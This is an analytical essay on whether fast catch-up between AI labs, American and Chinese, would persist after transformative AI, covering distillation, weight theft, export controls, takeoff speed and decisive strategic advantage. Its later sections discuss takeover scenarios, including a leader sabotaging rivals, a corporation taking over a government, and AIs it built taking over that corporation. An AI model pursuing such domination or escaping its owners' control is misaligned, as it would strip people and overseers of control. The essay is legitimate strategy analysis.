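# Does today's quick catch-up in AI predict how long a lead would last after transformative AI?

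## The question and the terms it needs

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have so far held their leads only briefly. When one releases a model that can do something new, its competitors release models that can do much the same within months. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that in November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, said the American companies are usually a few months apart at most, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months.

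Some people infer from this record that because followers have caught up in months, they will still do so once AI has transformed the economy, and nobody will ever hold a lasting lead. Critics agree that followers have caught up quickly but reject the inference. They argue that the later leader, unlike any before it, will have AI good enough to guard its secrets, speed up its research or work against its rivals. If they are right, the close races of recent years are a poor guide to that later one.

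### Terms

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and the pace of research at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. An example would be AI workers that took over most of the world's office and laboratory work, so that decades of progress fitted into a few years. A chatbot that saves every lawyer an hour a day falls well short of this threshold.

A fast follower is a developer that reaches the leader's level soon afterwards, usually at lower cost, by building on what the leader has shown or released. The article *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, illustrates the advantage with two identical labs. One waits a few months and buys the same training data for a tenth of the price, so it gets the same results and has money left for something else.

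Diffusion is the spread of methods, models and know-how from the leader to others, by any route. A published paper can diffuse a training technique, and so can a researcher who changes employers. One route that comes up constantly in this debate is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A follower might put a million mathematics questions to the leader's model, collect the worked answers and train its own model to produce similar ones. The follower's model then imitates the leader's. To run the leader's model itself, the follower needs its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. If a spy copies the weights, the spy's employer avoids the cost of training but still needs chips to run the model.

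Automated AI research means AI systems doing most of the work of designing, testing and training their successors. The term would fit a company where models propose, run and interpret the experiments while a few people set the goals, but not an engineer who lets a model write some code. AI development has begun to move in this direction. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI.

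The last term, decisive strategic advantage, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and means an advantage large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. A state would have one if it could disable every other state's nuclear forces at little risk to itself, but a company would not have one just because its chatbot outsold all the others. A lead can last for decades without becoming decisive, and a lead of a few weeks could in theory become decisive if its holder acts before it ends.

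### A lead in months and a lead in ability

People who argue about "the lead" often mean different things by it. A time lead is how long the follower will need to reach the level the leader has now. A capability gap is the difference in ability between the two at one moment, on a stated scale.

Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on a test and the follower's scores 95, while both improve by 10 points a year. The capability gap is 5 points and the time lead is six months. If both instead improve by 40 points a year and the follower stays six months behind, the capability gap grows to 20 points. If the gap stays at 5 points at that faster pace, the time lead shrinks to a month and a half. In this second case, the follower is catching up when the lead is measured in months but not when it is measured in points.

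The faster pace in the example is plausible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff at the company's invitation. As WPXI reports, METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI. The estimate covers only one company and one kind of task. Still, a follower six months behind such a company at both dates would have more progress to make up at the later date, because the company would have made those six months of progress at a faster pace.

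A time lead can mean two things. One is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level, which is what any measured lag shows. The other is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level, which is what the dispute is about. The two are equal only if the follower covers the ground as fast as the leader did. If the leader went from level 95 to level 100 in six months with a huge stock of chips, a follower with a tenth of the chips and nobody to learn from could need far longer.

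The size of a lead also depends on which capability is measured. Bauschard (2026) complains in *The Race to What?* that people who talk about leading in AI rarely specify which capabilities they mean, by how much and for how long. The lead does differ from field to field. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese models come closest to American ones in agentic coding, meaning software work that a model carries out on its own over many steps. AI research is mostly software work, so an average over all fields could overstate the leader's margin in the field that matters most for building the next model.

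### Three claims inside the objection

The critics' reply contains three claims about what a leader with advanced AI could do:

1. It could secure its secrets. AI that finds flaws in software could find them in the leader's own defences first, and AI monitors could watch every access to the weights, so that models and methods stop leaking out.
2. It could outpace other researchers. A leader that automates its research would improve its AI, the better AI would do better research, and followers that still depended on human researchers would fall further behind each month.
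3. It could obstruct its rivals, for example by sabotaging their data centres, cutting off their supply of chips or threatening them until they stop.

Each claim can be true while the other two are false. A leader that leaks nothing will still lose its lead if its rivals make the same discoveries on their own. If the leader produces new methods faster than others can absorb the old ones, it might stay ahead even if everything leaks. Obstruction can work even on a rival that is technically almost level. The claims also need different kinds of evidence. The first depends on computer security and personnel, the second on how research output responds to more and better researchers, and the third on military and economic power.

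People often make these claims together. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reviews what experts have published and describes a "dominance doctrine" that links the second claim to the third. In this doctrine, once AI does most of the work of AI research, any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow, so even a small initial lead becomes insurmountable. The leader then builds new weapons with its superior AI and stops all other AI programmes by using or threatening to use them. This argument also depends partly on the first claim, because a rival that stole the weights halfway through would have the same automated researcher as the leader, and automated research would no longer widen the gap.

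The statements that Amadori and colleagues collect vary in boldness. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months could plausibly be decisive if AI research accelerates very quickly. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in a paper critical of race rhetoric, concedes only that a "phase change" might at some point let the leader make its advantage permanent. Anthropic predicted in a pitch deck that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Amodei's remark of November 2026 about gaps of a few months is hard to reconcile with that forecast. It is weaker evidence against the idea that AI-accelerated research could make a lead last, because AI was not yet doing most of the research when those companies trained those models.

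### When a trend stops being a guide

A trend predicts the future only while its causes persist. A shop that has sold more umbrellas every month since August can't assume that sales will keep rising through next July, because the rainy season that drove them will have ended. To forecast the lag between leader and follower after transformative AI, we need to know what has kept it short so far and which of those causes would persist.

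ChinaTalk calls the main causes of today's quick catch-up "drafting", after the cycling term for riding close behind the leader, where there is less wind and keeping up takes much less effort. On its account, Chinese developers distil American models, adopt efficiency gains that American labs have already proven, buy specialised training data after its price has dropped, and read blog posts about promising techniques. Spies may also steal secrets or weights, ideas spread at parties in San Francisco, and smugglers and foreign cloud companies supply American chips.

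The same article estimates how much this helps. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the top American labs have about sixteen times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Based on how ability has risen with computing power in the past, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. The think tank estimates that distillation shortens the lead by about six and a half months, which leaves a lag close to the one that outside observers measure. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole shortens it somewhat more, and concludes that China trails by six or seven months and would trail by 13 or 14 without drafting.

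These figures are rough because there is little evidence on how much distillation helps, as ChinaTalk concedes, and because the 13 months are extrapolated from past conditions. But even if the numbers are far off, the estimate suggests that the lag is short because one large effect partly offsets another. Without the advantage of following close behind, the lag would roughly double, even if Chinese and American researchers' abilities stayed the same.

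Some causes of quick catch-up might weaken if the leader had far better AI, while others seem more likely to last. Distillation requires access to the leader's model, so it would stop if the leader kept its best systems for its own use. Even delaying releases would limit it. ChinaTalk estimates that if American labs held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of new models to learn from. Theft and gossip would also diminish if the leader's security improved enough. But once a company has shown that something can be done, its rivals know where to look, and better security can't undo that.

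The effects on the leader's side could also change. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage in AI computing power at nine to one and argues that it will matter more as AI improves, because the same chips will then run AI researchers and their experiments. If so, the 13 months in the estimate above would be too low for that period.

The causes of quick catch-up might get stronger after transformative AI. Followers will have advanced AI too, perhaps a few months after the leader, and they could use it to reconstruct the leader's methods or break into its networks. Changing conditions are a reason to trust the old trend less, but they don't show that leads will last. Anyone who predicts that leads will last has to identify which causes of catch-up will fail and argue that the remaining ones will be too weak to close the gap.

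### Superintelligence might still be easy to copy

Jake Sullivan, who was President Joe Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman wrote an essay for *Foreign Affairs* that Kritik Bakis republished as *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They treat how powerful AI becomes and how safe the leader's position is as separate matters, so more powerful AI need not make the leader safer. They ask three questions. Will AI progress accelerate toward superintelligence, which they define as AI that far outpaces humans and can keep improving itself, or will it level off for a long period? Will rivals find breakthroughs easy or hard to copy? Is China racing for the frontier, or does it plan to imitate later? Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds.

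In the first two worlds, superintelligence is achievable but hard to copy, because frontier work depends on hardware, data and expertise that a rival cannot quickly reproduce. In the third and fourth, it is also achievable but easy to copy, through espionage, leaked weights, distillation or clever training on older chips. In World Three, where China is also racing, the technology spreads widely, and Sullivan and Feldman expect many of the companies that make the breakthroughs to fail because imitators take their profits. In World Five, there is no superintelligence, but breakthroughs are still hard to copy. Whether superintelligence is coming is therefore a separate question from whether its inventor will keep the lead.

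Easy copying would shorten a lead without making it worthless. Even in World Three, on their account, letting a rival arrive first opens a window of vulnerability, and if progress compounds, whoever arrives first starts building on its gains earlier. In World Four, where China is not racing, Washington could use a brief lead to keep everyone else from reaching the frontier, so the critics' third claim could hold there even though their first fails.

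The reason copying is easy also matters to them. If China had built its own supply of advanced chips, American export controls would be essentially useless. If copying were easy because of distillation, theft or the spread of algorithms, the controls could still slow China down.

A grid of this kind can show that the combinations are conceivable, but not how likely each one is or whether the answer to one question affects the answer to another. The critics have a fair point here. Their three claims amount to saying that superintelligence makes catching up hard once a leader has it. Sullivan and Feldman allow for this. They treat a self-reinforcing lead, which nobody can ever close, as the extreme case of "hard to catch up", and they choose not to assume it as a baseline.

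### What hangs on the answer

The belief that winning at AI brings a lasting prize encourages racing. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that President Donald Trump opposed calls to slow AI development, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei wants to slow down, but in his essay of September 2026 he argued that democracies can do so only within a margin "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". If they slow by more than that, he wrote, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, quotes this passage and reports getting no clear answer when asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. ChinaTalk considers the margin wider than many assume, because followers who rely on the leader's progress also slow somewhat when the leader does. By November, Amodei sounded somewhat less worried. In *We Must Pace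 the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still insisted that authoritarian states must not build AI first. But according to the blogger thezvi's summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he also held that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

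## The case that rivals will keep catching up

People who expect rivals to keep catching up can draw on economics and the history of technology as well as the record so far. Both fields offer reasons why a leader might struggle to get far ahead, or to gain much from its lead, even when AI does most of the research.

### What secrecy costs the leader

In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano debated this question online with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who had argued that a leading project could lengthen its lead by hoarding its own discoveries while using everyone else's. Christiano, who expected AI to bring something like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster, replied that hoarding is a poor way to stay ahead. Companies sell the use of their technology and spend the income on developing more. A project that refuses to sell gives up this income, so it buys less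 computing power than its competitors and falls further behind them each year. It also has to pay to use its competitors' inventions.

Suppose two projects each spend $10 billion in their first year. One keeps its models secret and raises $10 billion a year from investors. The other sells its models, and the sales let it double its spending every year. In the fourth year, the seller spends $80 billion, eight times as much as the secretive project. If sales had let it raise its spending by only 10% a year, it would be spending about $13 billion, and the secretive project's discoveries might well make up the difference. A project can therefore keep its models secret while the economy grows slowly, but transformative AI would make the economy grow fast, and the project could not then stay secretive for long without falling behind.

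On this view, nobody has to organise an alliance to contain the leader. Christiano expected the alliance to look much like the existing world economy, in which thousands of firms trade technology and together advance faster than any firm that opts out. Kokotajlo, by contrast, thought a few people would need to control the alliance tightly to stop its discoveries from leaking to the leader.

He also thought that one company could get ahead of the rest of the world only if markets failed badly. To own more computing power than everyone else combined, a company would already need a large share of all the world's spending, which would make it more like a coalition of states than a project. Alternatively, a company with a small share of the world's computing power, but more than any other single company, might win because research works much better at large scale. But then investors would be missing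 a huge profit by leaving the remaining chips scattered among smaller projects. Christiano didn't rule this out, but he thought that anyone who predicts it should explain why investors would make such an expensive mistake.

Kokotajlo answered that investors can be patient. DeepMind, Google's sister company, had not yet made a profit and was losing about a billion dollars a year, which its parent company covered. A project that seemed a few years away from human-level AI should have no trouble finding backers for those years. The programmer Wei Dai objected that if AI made the economy grow as fast as Christiano imagined, the world might put a tenth of its output into AI research, and even Google couldn't keep up without selling something. Kokotajlo largely accepted this. The people rich enough to fund the leading project one year would be much poorer by comparison a few years later, so the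 lead of a project that sold nothing would shrink along with its share of the funding.

Christiano's argument depends on a general economic boom arriving before the leader has finished, and he acknowledged that it might not. AI might accelerate AI research well before it accelerates the rest of the economy. The sellers would then have no boom to enrich them, and a few years of investors' money could be enough for the leader. Wei Dai doubted that companies would be farsighted enough to give up the profits, but the strategy could still work for one that was.

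Wei Dai also suggested a better reply to Christiano, which is that a company can sell a service without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. An AI company could likewise sell its model's answers, keep its method secret and forbid customers to use the answers for AI research. Developers that sell access to a model but keep its weights private already do roughly this. Customers can still distil the answers into their own models, and a developer that restricts access to prevent this loses sales. Some of Christiano's trade-off therefore remains, but it is much milder than having to choose between selling and secrecy.

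Another gap in the argument is that it shows why hoarders would lose but doesn't rule out a seller winning. Christiano himself allowed that a company whose technology made it far more productive than everyone else could take over the world by selling products. Kokotajlo was sceptical, because a company that successful would attract attention until a government taxed or nationalised it or competitors copied it. But another participant pointed out that if the world economy grew a hundredfold, the revenues of a few AI and chip companies might grow fifty times as much as those of a typical company. In that case, ordinary trade could concentrate power instead of spreading it.

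States are the hardest case for Christiano's argument. A government can fund a secret project out of taxes instead of selling anything, and if publicly available AI makes its economy boom, the project's budget grows too. Hoarding AI then no longer leaves the project short of money. A large state also starts much closer to the size of the world economy. A project that spends a billion dollars a year amounts to about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy and would have to double about 17 times to match the whole, while a country that produces a quarter of the world's output would have to double only twice.

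Christiano conceded that a major power could pull ahead of the others technologically and eventually win a war easily, and he expected this to take less and less time as economic and technological progress accelerates. So his argument is a reason to doubt that a company could outrun the world in secret, but only a weak reason to doubt that the United States or China could. This concession matters because most people who want to race worry mainly about rival states.

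### What the next step costs

A second argument for quick catch-up applies to states as well as companies. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) argue that the United States can't remain the only country with very advanced AI. They think that powerful AI mostly takes scale and skill, that China has plenty of skilled engineers, and that Washington can't forever stop China from acquiring more computing power. They accept that export controls have slowed China but think the controls only delay its catching up.

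They also appeal to scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data that went into it. These show diminishing returns: ten times the computing power yields much less than ten times the performance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, infer that it is harder to push the frontier forward than to catch up with it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least equals the most competent humans in every cognitive field.)

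Suppose, for illustration, that every tenfold increase in computing power adds 10 points to a model's score. A leader that has used 1,000 units of computing power scores 30, and a follower that has used 100 units scores 20. The follower needs 900 more units to reach the leader's present score, while the leader needs 9,000 more, ten times as many, to gain its next 10 points. The follower may need fewer than 900, because it can distil the leader's model.

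But with the same numbers, a leader that always has ten times as much computing power as the follower will always be 10 points ahead. Diminishing returns stop the leader's advantage in chips from producing an ever larger capability gap, but they don't close the gap. To catch up, the follower must either multiply its computing power faster than the leader does or get more out of each unit.

Brundage and Werner predict that China will have very powerful AI even if it remains behind America's, but they don't claim that the gap will close. In *New Article with Grace Werner*, Brundage speaks of "the impossibility of an AGI monopoly", and a China that stayed one year behind for decades would prevent a monopoly. Scaling laws can't settle the separate question of whether such a follower would be safe from the leader.

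Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also acknowledge that the cost asymmetry might fail, because future AI systems may find more efficient ways to train their successors, and these gains need not diminish as the gains from chips and data do. The leader could then pull away without buying more chips. This would not last if each round of improvements were smaller than the one before, but nobody knows whether that would happen. The asymmetry is therefore much better established for buying more computing power than for automated research.

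### The "durable lead" assumption

Governments that want to drop safety rules to win the AI race assume that a burst of speed now will produce a lasting lead. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) calls this the "durable lead assumption" and rejects it. Defenders of the assumption argue that followers can't afford data centres that cost billions of dollars, that export controls deny them the best chips, and that customers won't want to pay to replace the AI built into the software they already use.

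Abiri counters with figures from Stanford's AI Index for 2025. In January 2024 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers. By February 2025 the lead was 1.7%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024, and on a mathematics test it fell from 24.3 to 1.6. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

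These numbers show that money and chips alone didn't preserve the American lead in test scores. They are weaker evidence of how many months the lead was. Tests like MMLU have a maximum score, so once the leader nears it, followers will narrow the gap even if the leader is still improving at things the test doesn't measure. Chatbot Arena has no such maximum, but users may fail to notice which model is better on problems they couldn't solve themselves. The figures also stop in early 2025, before AI had taken over much of AI research.

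Abiri's explanation for the convergence is more useful here, because it helps us judge which causes might last. Training a model to the level of OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020, the year of its release, and $450,000 two years later. Developers also released 65.7% of the foundation models of 2023 openly, up from 44.4% the year before. And when researchers change jobs, a confidentiality agreement can stop them from handing over a document, but not from using the judgement they acquired at their last employer.

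DeepSeek, the best-known example of cheap catch-up, is less clear-cut than it looks. The Chinese company matched OpenAI's o1 model in January 2025 after spending $6 million on training, against roughly $100 million for its American competitors. But Abiri acknowledges the full cost of development was probably much higher. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also disputes that DeepSeek's models, or Kimi K2 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, are strong evidence that China uses computing power more efficiently. Training gets cheaper for everyone over time, so a company that trains its model later should pay less even if its engineers are no better.

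Anthropic has in effect replied to Abiri by publishing two scenarios for 2028, by which time it expects transformative AI to have arrived. In one, the United States has tightened its export controls and disrupted distillation, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, the United States has done neither, and Chinese companies have caught up to the frontier. If that is right, whether the lead lasts depends on policy. Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. But even its account offers little support for the idea that a lead will maintain itself, since in the second scenario the lead disappears because the United States didn't defend it.

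Abiri says much less about a lead after AI begins to improve itself. Bostrom argues that the first developer to reach that point would gain compounding advantages. Abiri replies that early regulation of nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and biotechnology benefited the countries that complied with it. That may be a good reason to regulate AI, but it doesn't show whether self-improving AI would widen a lead. Abiri also accepts that even a one-year lead could justify the risks of racing if it brought decisive benefits, so the case for racing depends largely on what a leader could do in a year.

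### How slowly a lead becomes power

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be decisive. People who favour racing seem to imagine that, at some level of capability, AI gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage over anyone even one level below. But perhaps a developer at level 30 could dominate rivals still at level 15 and not one at level 29. Followers would then be safe without drawing level, as long as they didn't fall far behind.

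Christiano seems to have had a similar view. *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page on the personal wiki Issawiki, tentatively reconstructs it. On this reading, he expects the runners-up to have AI almost as good as the winner's, so they can fight back fairly effectively and soon reach the winner's current level, though the winner will have moved on by then. The same page describes how this could fail. AI might improve gradually for years and then leap forward once it crosses some threshold of general intelligence. A follower just short of the threshold would then benefit very little from having been nearly level.

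Even a large technical lead takes time to turn into military strength. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, argue that this takes decades for general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses throughout the economy and depend on many complementary inventions. Their main example is electricity. Industry got its first dynamos in the 1870s, but electricity didn't have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s. Replacing a factory's steam engine with one big electric motor saved hardly any energy. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. Armed forces were also slow, because they had to learn to use electricity in searchlights, gun control, telephones and radio, and train people to work with it. If AI follows the same timetable from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its largest military effects may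 not come until around the 2050s.

This would give followers time to catch up. A leader six months ahead would have six months to do what took armies half a century with electricity. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that military strength depends mainly on large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and that slow progress in robotics could limit how fast a leader can build them.

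But Ding and Dafoe explicitly deny that laggards always catch up. Other scholars, among them Michael Horowitz, had suggested that commercial AI could spread quickly to the world's armed forces and make first-mover advantages hard to keep. Ding and Dafoe answer with the example of Russia, which took until 1930 to produce as much electricity per head as Britain had in 1910, putting it twenty years behind. Russia could match the best foreign navies in particular devices, such as submarines, but it lacked the industry and the technicians to electrify its forces as a whole. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had just 25 telephones, and the Germans intercepted its marching orders and captured 100,000 men.

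The slow spread of a technology protects followers only if they have the industry to use it. China is better placed than Russia was, since it already outdoes America at most forms of advanced manufacturing, according to Astral Codex Ten. A country with little industry would have less reason to expect to catch up, even if it could download an excellent model.

The delay may also shrink. Ding and Dafoe cite evidence that newer general-purpose technologies have raised productivity sooner than older ones did. Transformative AI could shorten the delay much more, because it could supply the engineers whose scarcity held electrification back, though factories and power stations would still take time to build. If the delay fell from the half-century that electricity needed to five years, a six-month lead would still be too short to exploit, but if it fell to six months, followers would lose most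 of the protection it gives them.

### What has to stay true

Rivals will keep catching up after transformative AI only if the leader's progress continues to make theirs easier. Staff who change employers will help rivals less once AI does most of the research, because AI systems can't resign and join a competitor. Followers would then depend more on other ways of benefiting from the leader's progress and on their own AI.

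For this argument to hold, further improvements must also get harder fast enough to offset the leader's better researchers. If each generation of AI made the next one easier to build, the leader would have less need for the income it gave up by hoarding, and the higher cost of frontier work would no longer hold it back.

Finally, followers must be able to keep buying chips, building data centres and running experiments until they have caught up. Christiano assumes that they can trade freely and that nobody stops them. If a state took the lead, funded its work from taxes and found a quick way to turn better AI into force, its rivals could lose that freedom while only months behind.

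## The case that advanced AI will end quick catch-up

Before today's language models existed, Bostrom argued in a chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that one AI project could leave all the others behind. KatjaGrace (2014) summarises the chapter in *Superintelligence 7*, a post for an online reading group. Bostrom asks whether a single project could get far enough ahead to dictate the future. His answer depends mostly on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, a transition he calls the takeoff.

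### Why the speed of the takeoff matters

Bostrom distinguishes three takeoff speeds, according to *Superintelligence 6*, an earlier post for the same group. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Rival technology projects have typically been a few months to a few years apart. If the takeoff lasts a week and the runner-up is six months behind, the leader will finish before the runner-up starts. If it lasts thirty years, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. Bostrom thinks a moderate takeoff could produce either outcome.

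He describes the speed with a simple formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making an AI system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While humans do the research, optimization power grows slowly, because training a researcher takes years. Once AI does most of the work, each improvement also adds to the optimization power behind the next one. If a round of improvements doubles optimization power and raises recalcitrance by 50%, the AI will then improve a third faster than before. If recalcitrance triples instead, the AI will improve a third more slowly.

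Bostrom defines the crossover as the point at which an AI starts contributing more to its own improvement than everyone else does. Because progress may speed up sharply after that, the leader can win even if a rival's takeoff overlaps with its own. In Bostrom's example, the runner-up starts its takeoff six months after the leader. Each project takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before the runner-up reaches the crossover.

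In this example the runner-up is never more than six months behind. So Bostrom's argument depends on the leader using its few months of superiority to stop followers from catching up at all, not on followers becoming slower at it.

The United States had such an opportunity from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive advantage, and *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, calls superintelligence decisive in the same sense. But the Americans didn't use their monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb, and it caught up. It is uncertain whether they could have stopped it. One member of the reading group pointed out that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, so a few atomic bombs might not have crippled it.

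Bostrom also gives a reason why the lag between projects can't shrink to nothing. Two projects may bet on different approaches, and if the leader's turns out better, the runner-up may need months to switch, even if it can watch everything the leader does. Another reader objected that a rival with access to the leader's code could run it. That objection is good if the rival has the code and enough chips, but a rival that only knows roughly what the leader is doing would still have to rebuild the system.

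### Kokotajlo's argument from gradual progress

People who don't expect a sudden takeoff often conclude that no project could pull away. In a guest contribution to KatjaGrace's post, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that a project could win without so large a gain. Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's forecast of an industrial revolution 10 to 100 times faster than the first, with progress spread over many projects.

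Kokotajlo starts with military history. In chess, a player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He guesses that if countries had such ratings for war, Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. He claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He also thinks that in a dogfight between planes built 30 years apart, the newer planes would be limited only by their ammunition.

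No state got thirty years ahead of all the others. But if history runs 10 times faster, a three-year lead should give as much advantage as a thirty-year lead would have, and if it runs 100 times faster, a lead of just under four months should do the same. Leads of that length are common in technology today.

Kokotajlo explains how a project could build up such a lead while making only a small share of the world's discoveries. Suppose the rest of the world publishes 100 innovations a year, while the leading project makes 12 and the runner-up makes 10, and both keep theirs secret. After five years the leader can use 560 innovations and the runner-up 550. The leader has produced far fewer innovations than the rest of the world, but it has more to use than any other project. If having more innovations also helps a project to innovate, the gap grows even faster. Kokotajlo later withdrew his argument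 that such a lead has a reasonable chance of lasting, because a lead that grows when counted in innovations can shrink when counted in months. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he still holds that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive.

The leader must also keep its innovations secret for long enough. Kokotajlo expects leaks and successful spying to become only slightly more frequent during the takeoff, because the same kinds of people will work in the same kinds of institutions and use much the same internet. If progress is ten times as fast as in the industrial era and a secret still takes three years to reach a rival, it will be as outdated when it arrives as a thirty-year-old secret was in the industrial era. Stolen knowledge also takes time to use. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, but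 still took four years longer to build its own.

Kokotajlo admits that this step is one of the less certain ones, since AI could make spying easier as well as harder. His own historical example also counts against him. England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints and expertise anyway. He answers that a whole economy leaks far more than a single project. That seems right, although a project that sells its AI to millions of customers gives outsiders many more chances to learn from it than a secret laboratory does.

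Kokotajlo thinks investors, a parent company or a government could support a project that sells nothing for about five years, which Christiano doubted.

Kokotajlo imagines that the leading AI companies "go quiet" early in the takeoff. They take huge investments or become state projects, and they use everyone else's public research while keeping their own secret. Spying, sales and leaks cut the leader's initial one-year lead to six months, but by then progress is so fast that he thinks six months equal 15 to 150 years of the industrial era. His starting assumption, that progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as before, would make six months equal only 5 to 50 years, so he must be assuming that progress has by then accelerated to 30 to 300 times the old pace. Within his original range, a six-month lead would amount to thirty years only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

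Kokotajlo thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project, or a single AI, would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a future. This figure is his judgement rather than a calculation, and he described the essay as an argument by analogy, at best one among many. The figure covers only the ability to take over the world, which a project might decide not to use, or might use only to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects.

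### How far the analogy with industrial powers holds

The German army of 1939 is a weaker example than it looks. It relied on fuel, ores and other goods from the economy of 1939, and the Russia of 1910 couldn't have supplied what Germany bought from the Soviet Union up to 1941. In 1910, German tanks might have beaten every army they reached and then run out of fuel. Captured factories would have been little use until the Germans rebuilt them to make modern parts. A country's technology depends on what its suppliers can make, so a thirty-year lead over the whole world might be less useful than the same lead over one enemy.

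How large an advantage the leader needs also depends on what it wants to do. In 2001 the United States invaded Afghanistan, where most of the serious weapons dated from a war that had ended in 1989. The Americans removed the Taliban from power within months, but the Taliban returned to power twenty years later. A leader that only wanted to destroy its rivals' data centres could succeed with a smaller advantage than one that wanted to govern its rivals.

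The analogy is weakest when it is extended from nations to firms. Germany's advantage over the world of 1910 included tanks, aircraft and trained crews as well as knowledge. A company four months ahead in AI would have better software and perhaps better weapon designs, but someone would still have to build the weapons. Suppose research runs 100 times faster than in the industrial era and factories run only five times faster. A lead of 0.3 years would then equal thirty years of research at the industrial-era pace, but only a year and a half of production. Kokotajlo's arithmetic applies to military power only if production speeds up about as much as research, or if the leader finds a way to win that needs little production.

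In his later review, he says he was imagining a corporation that takes over the American government through lobbying and activism, not one that goes to war with it. The corporation would have the help of its technology and perhaps some dirty tricks, and in most cases AIs it had built or bought would already have taken over the corporation itself. Bostrom considers the opposite case, in which a government realises what is coming and takes control of the leading project. Either way, the project would end up with a state's army and factories, so Christiano's doubts about firms would matter less.

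Small groups have sometimes taken over large states. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's post, one participant cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an American empire with a few hundred Spaniards. Others replied that disease killed many of the defenders and that local rebels joined the invaders in large numbers. Kokotajlo answered that an AI would find human allies too. For example, it could advise one side in a war between humans and end up in charge afterward. Such alliances make conquest by a small group more plausible, but they also make it depend less on technology. If the Spaniards owed much of their success to disease and divisions among their enemies, we can't infer from their conquests how many months of lead in AI would be enough for a takeover.

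### A lead that grows by itself

The boldest current version of the view is the dominance doctrine. An obvious objection is that research needs chips and electricity as well as researchers. According to Amadori and colleagues, the doctrine's adherents reply that AI can help if these run short, perhaps by designing better chips and speeding up their production. Each side's rate of progress would then depend only on how good its best AI is at AI research, so the leader's advantage would keep growing without anyone having to protect it.

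For advanced AI to end quick catch-up, it would have to remove physical limits almost as quickly as it reached them. If a new chip factory still took years to build, the leader would have to work with roughly the chips it already had, and a follower with more chips might overtake it. Supporters of this view also assume that the leader will keep control of its superintelligence. If it doesn't, any lasting lead will belong to the AI instead.

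Some formal models of AI races assume that whoever comes second loses. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) models two players racing to deploy AGI when a failure would be a catastrophe for both. He sets the payoff for coming second at approximately zero, on the grounds that the first AGI will let its owner dominate every field.

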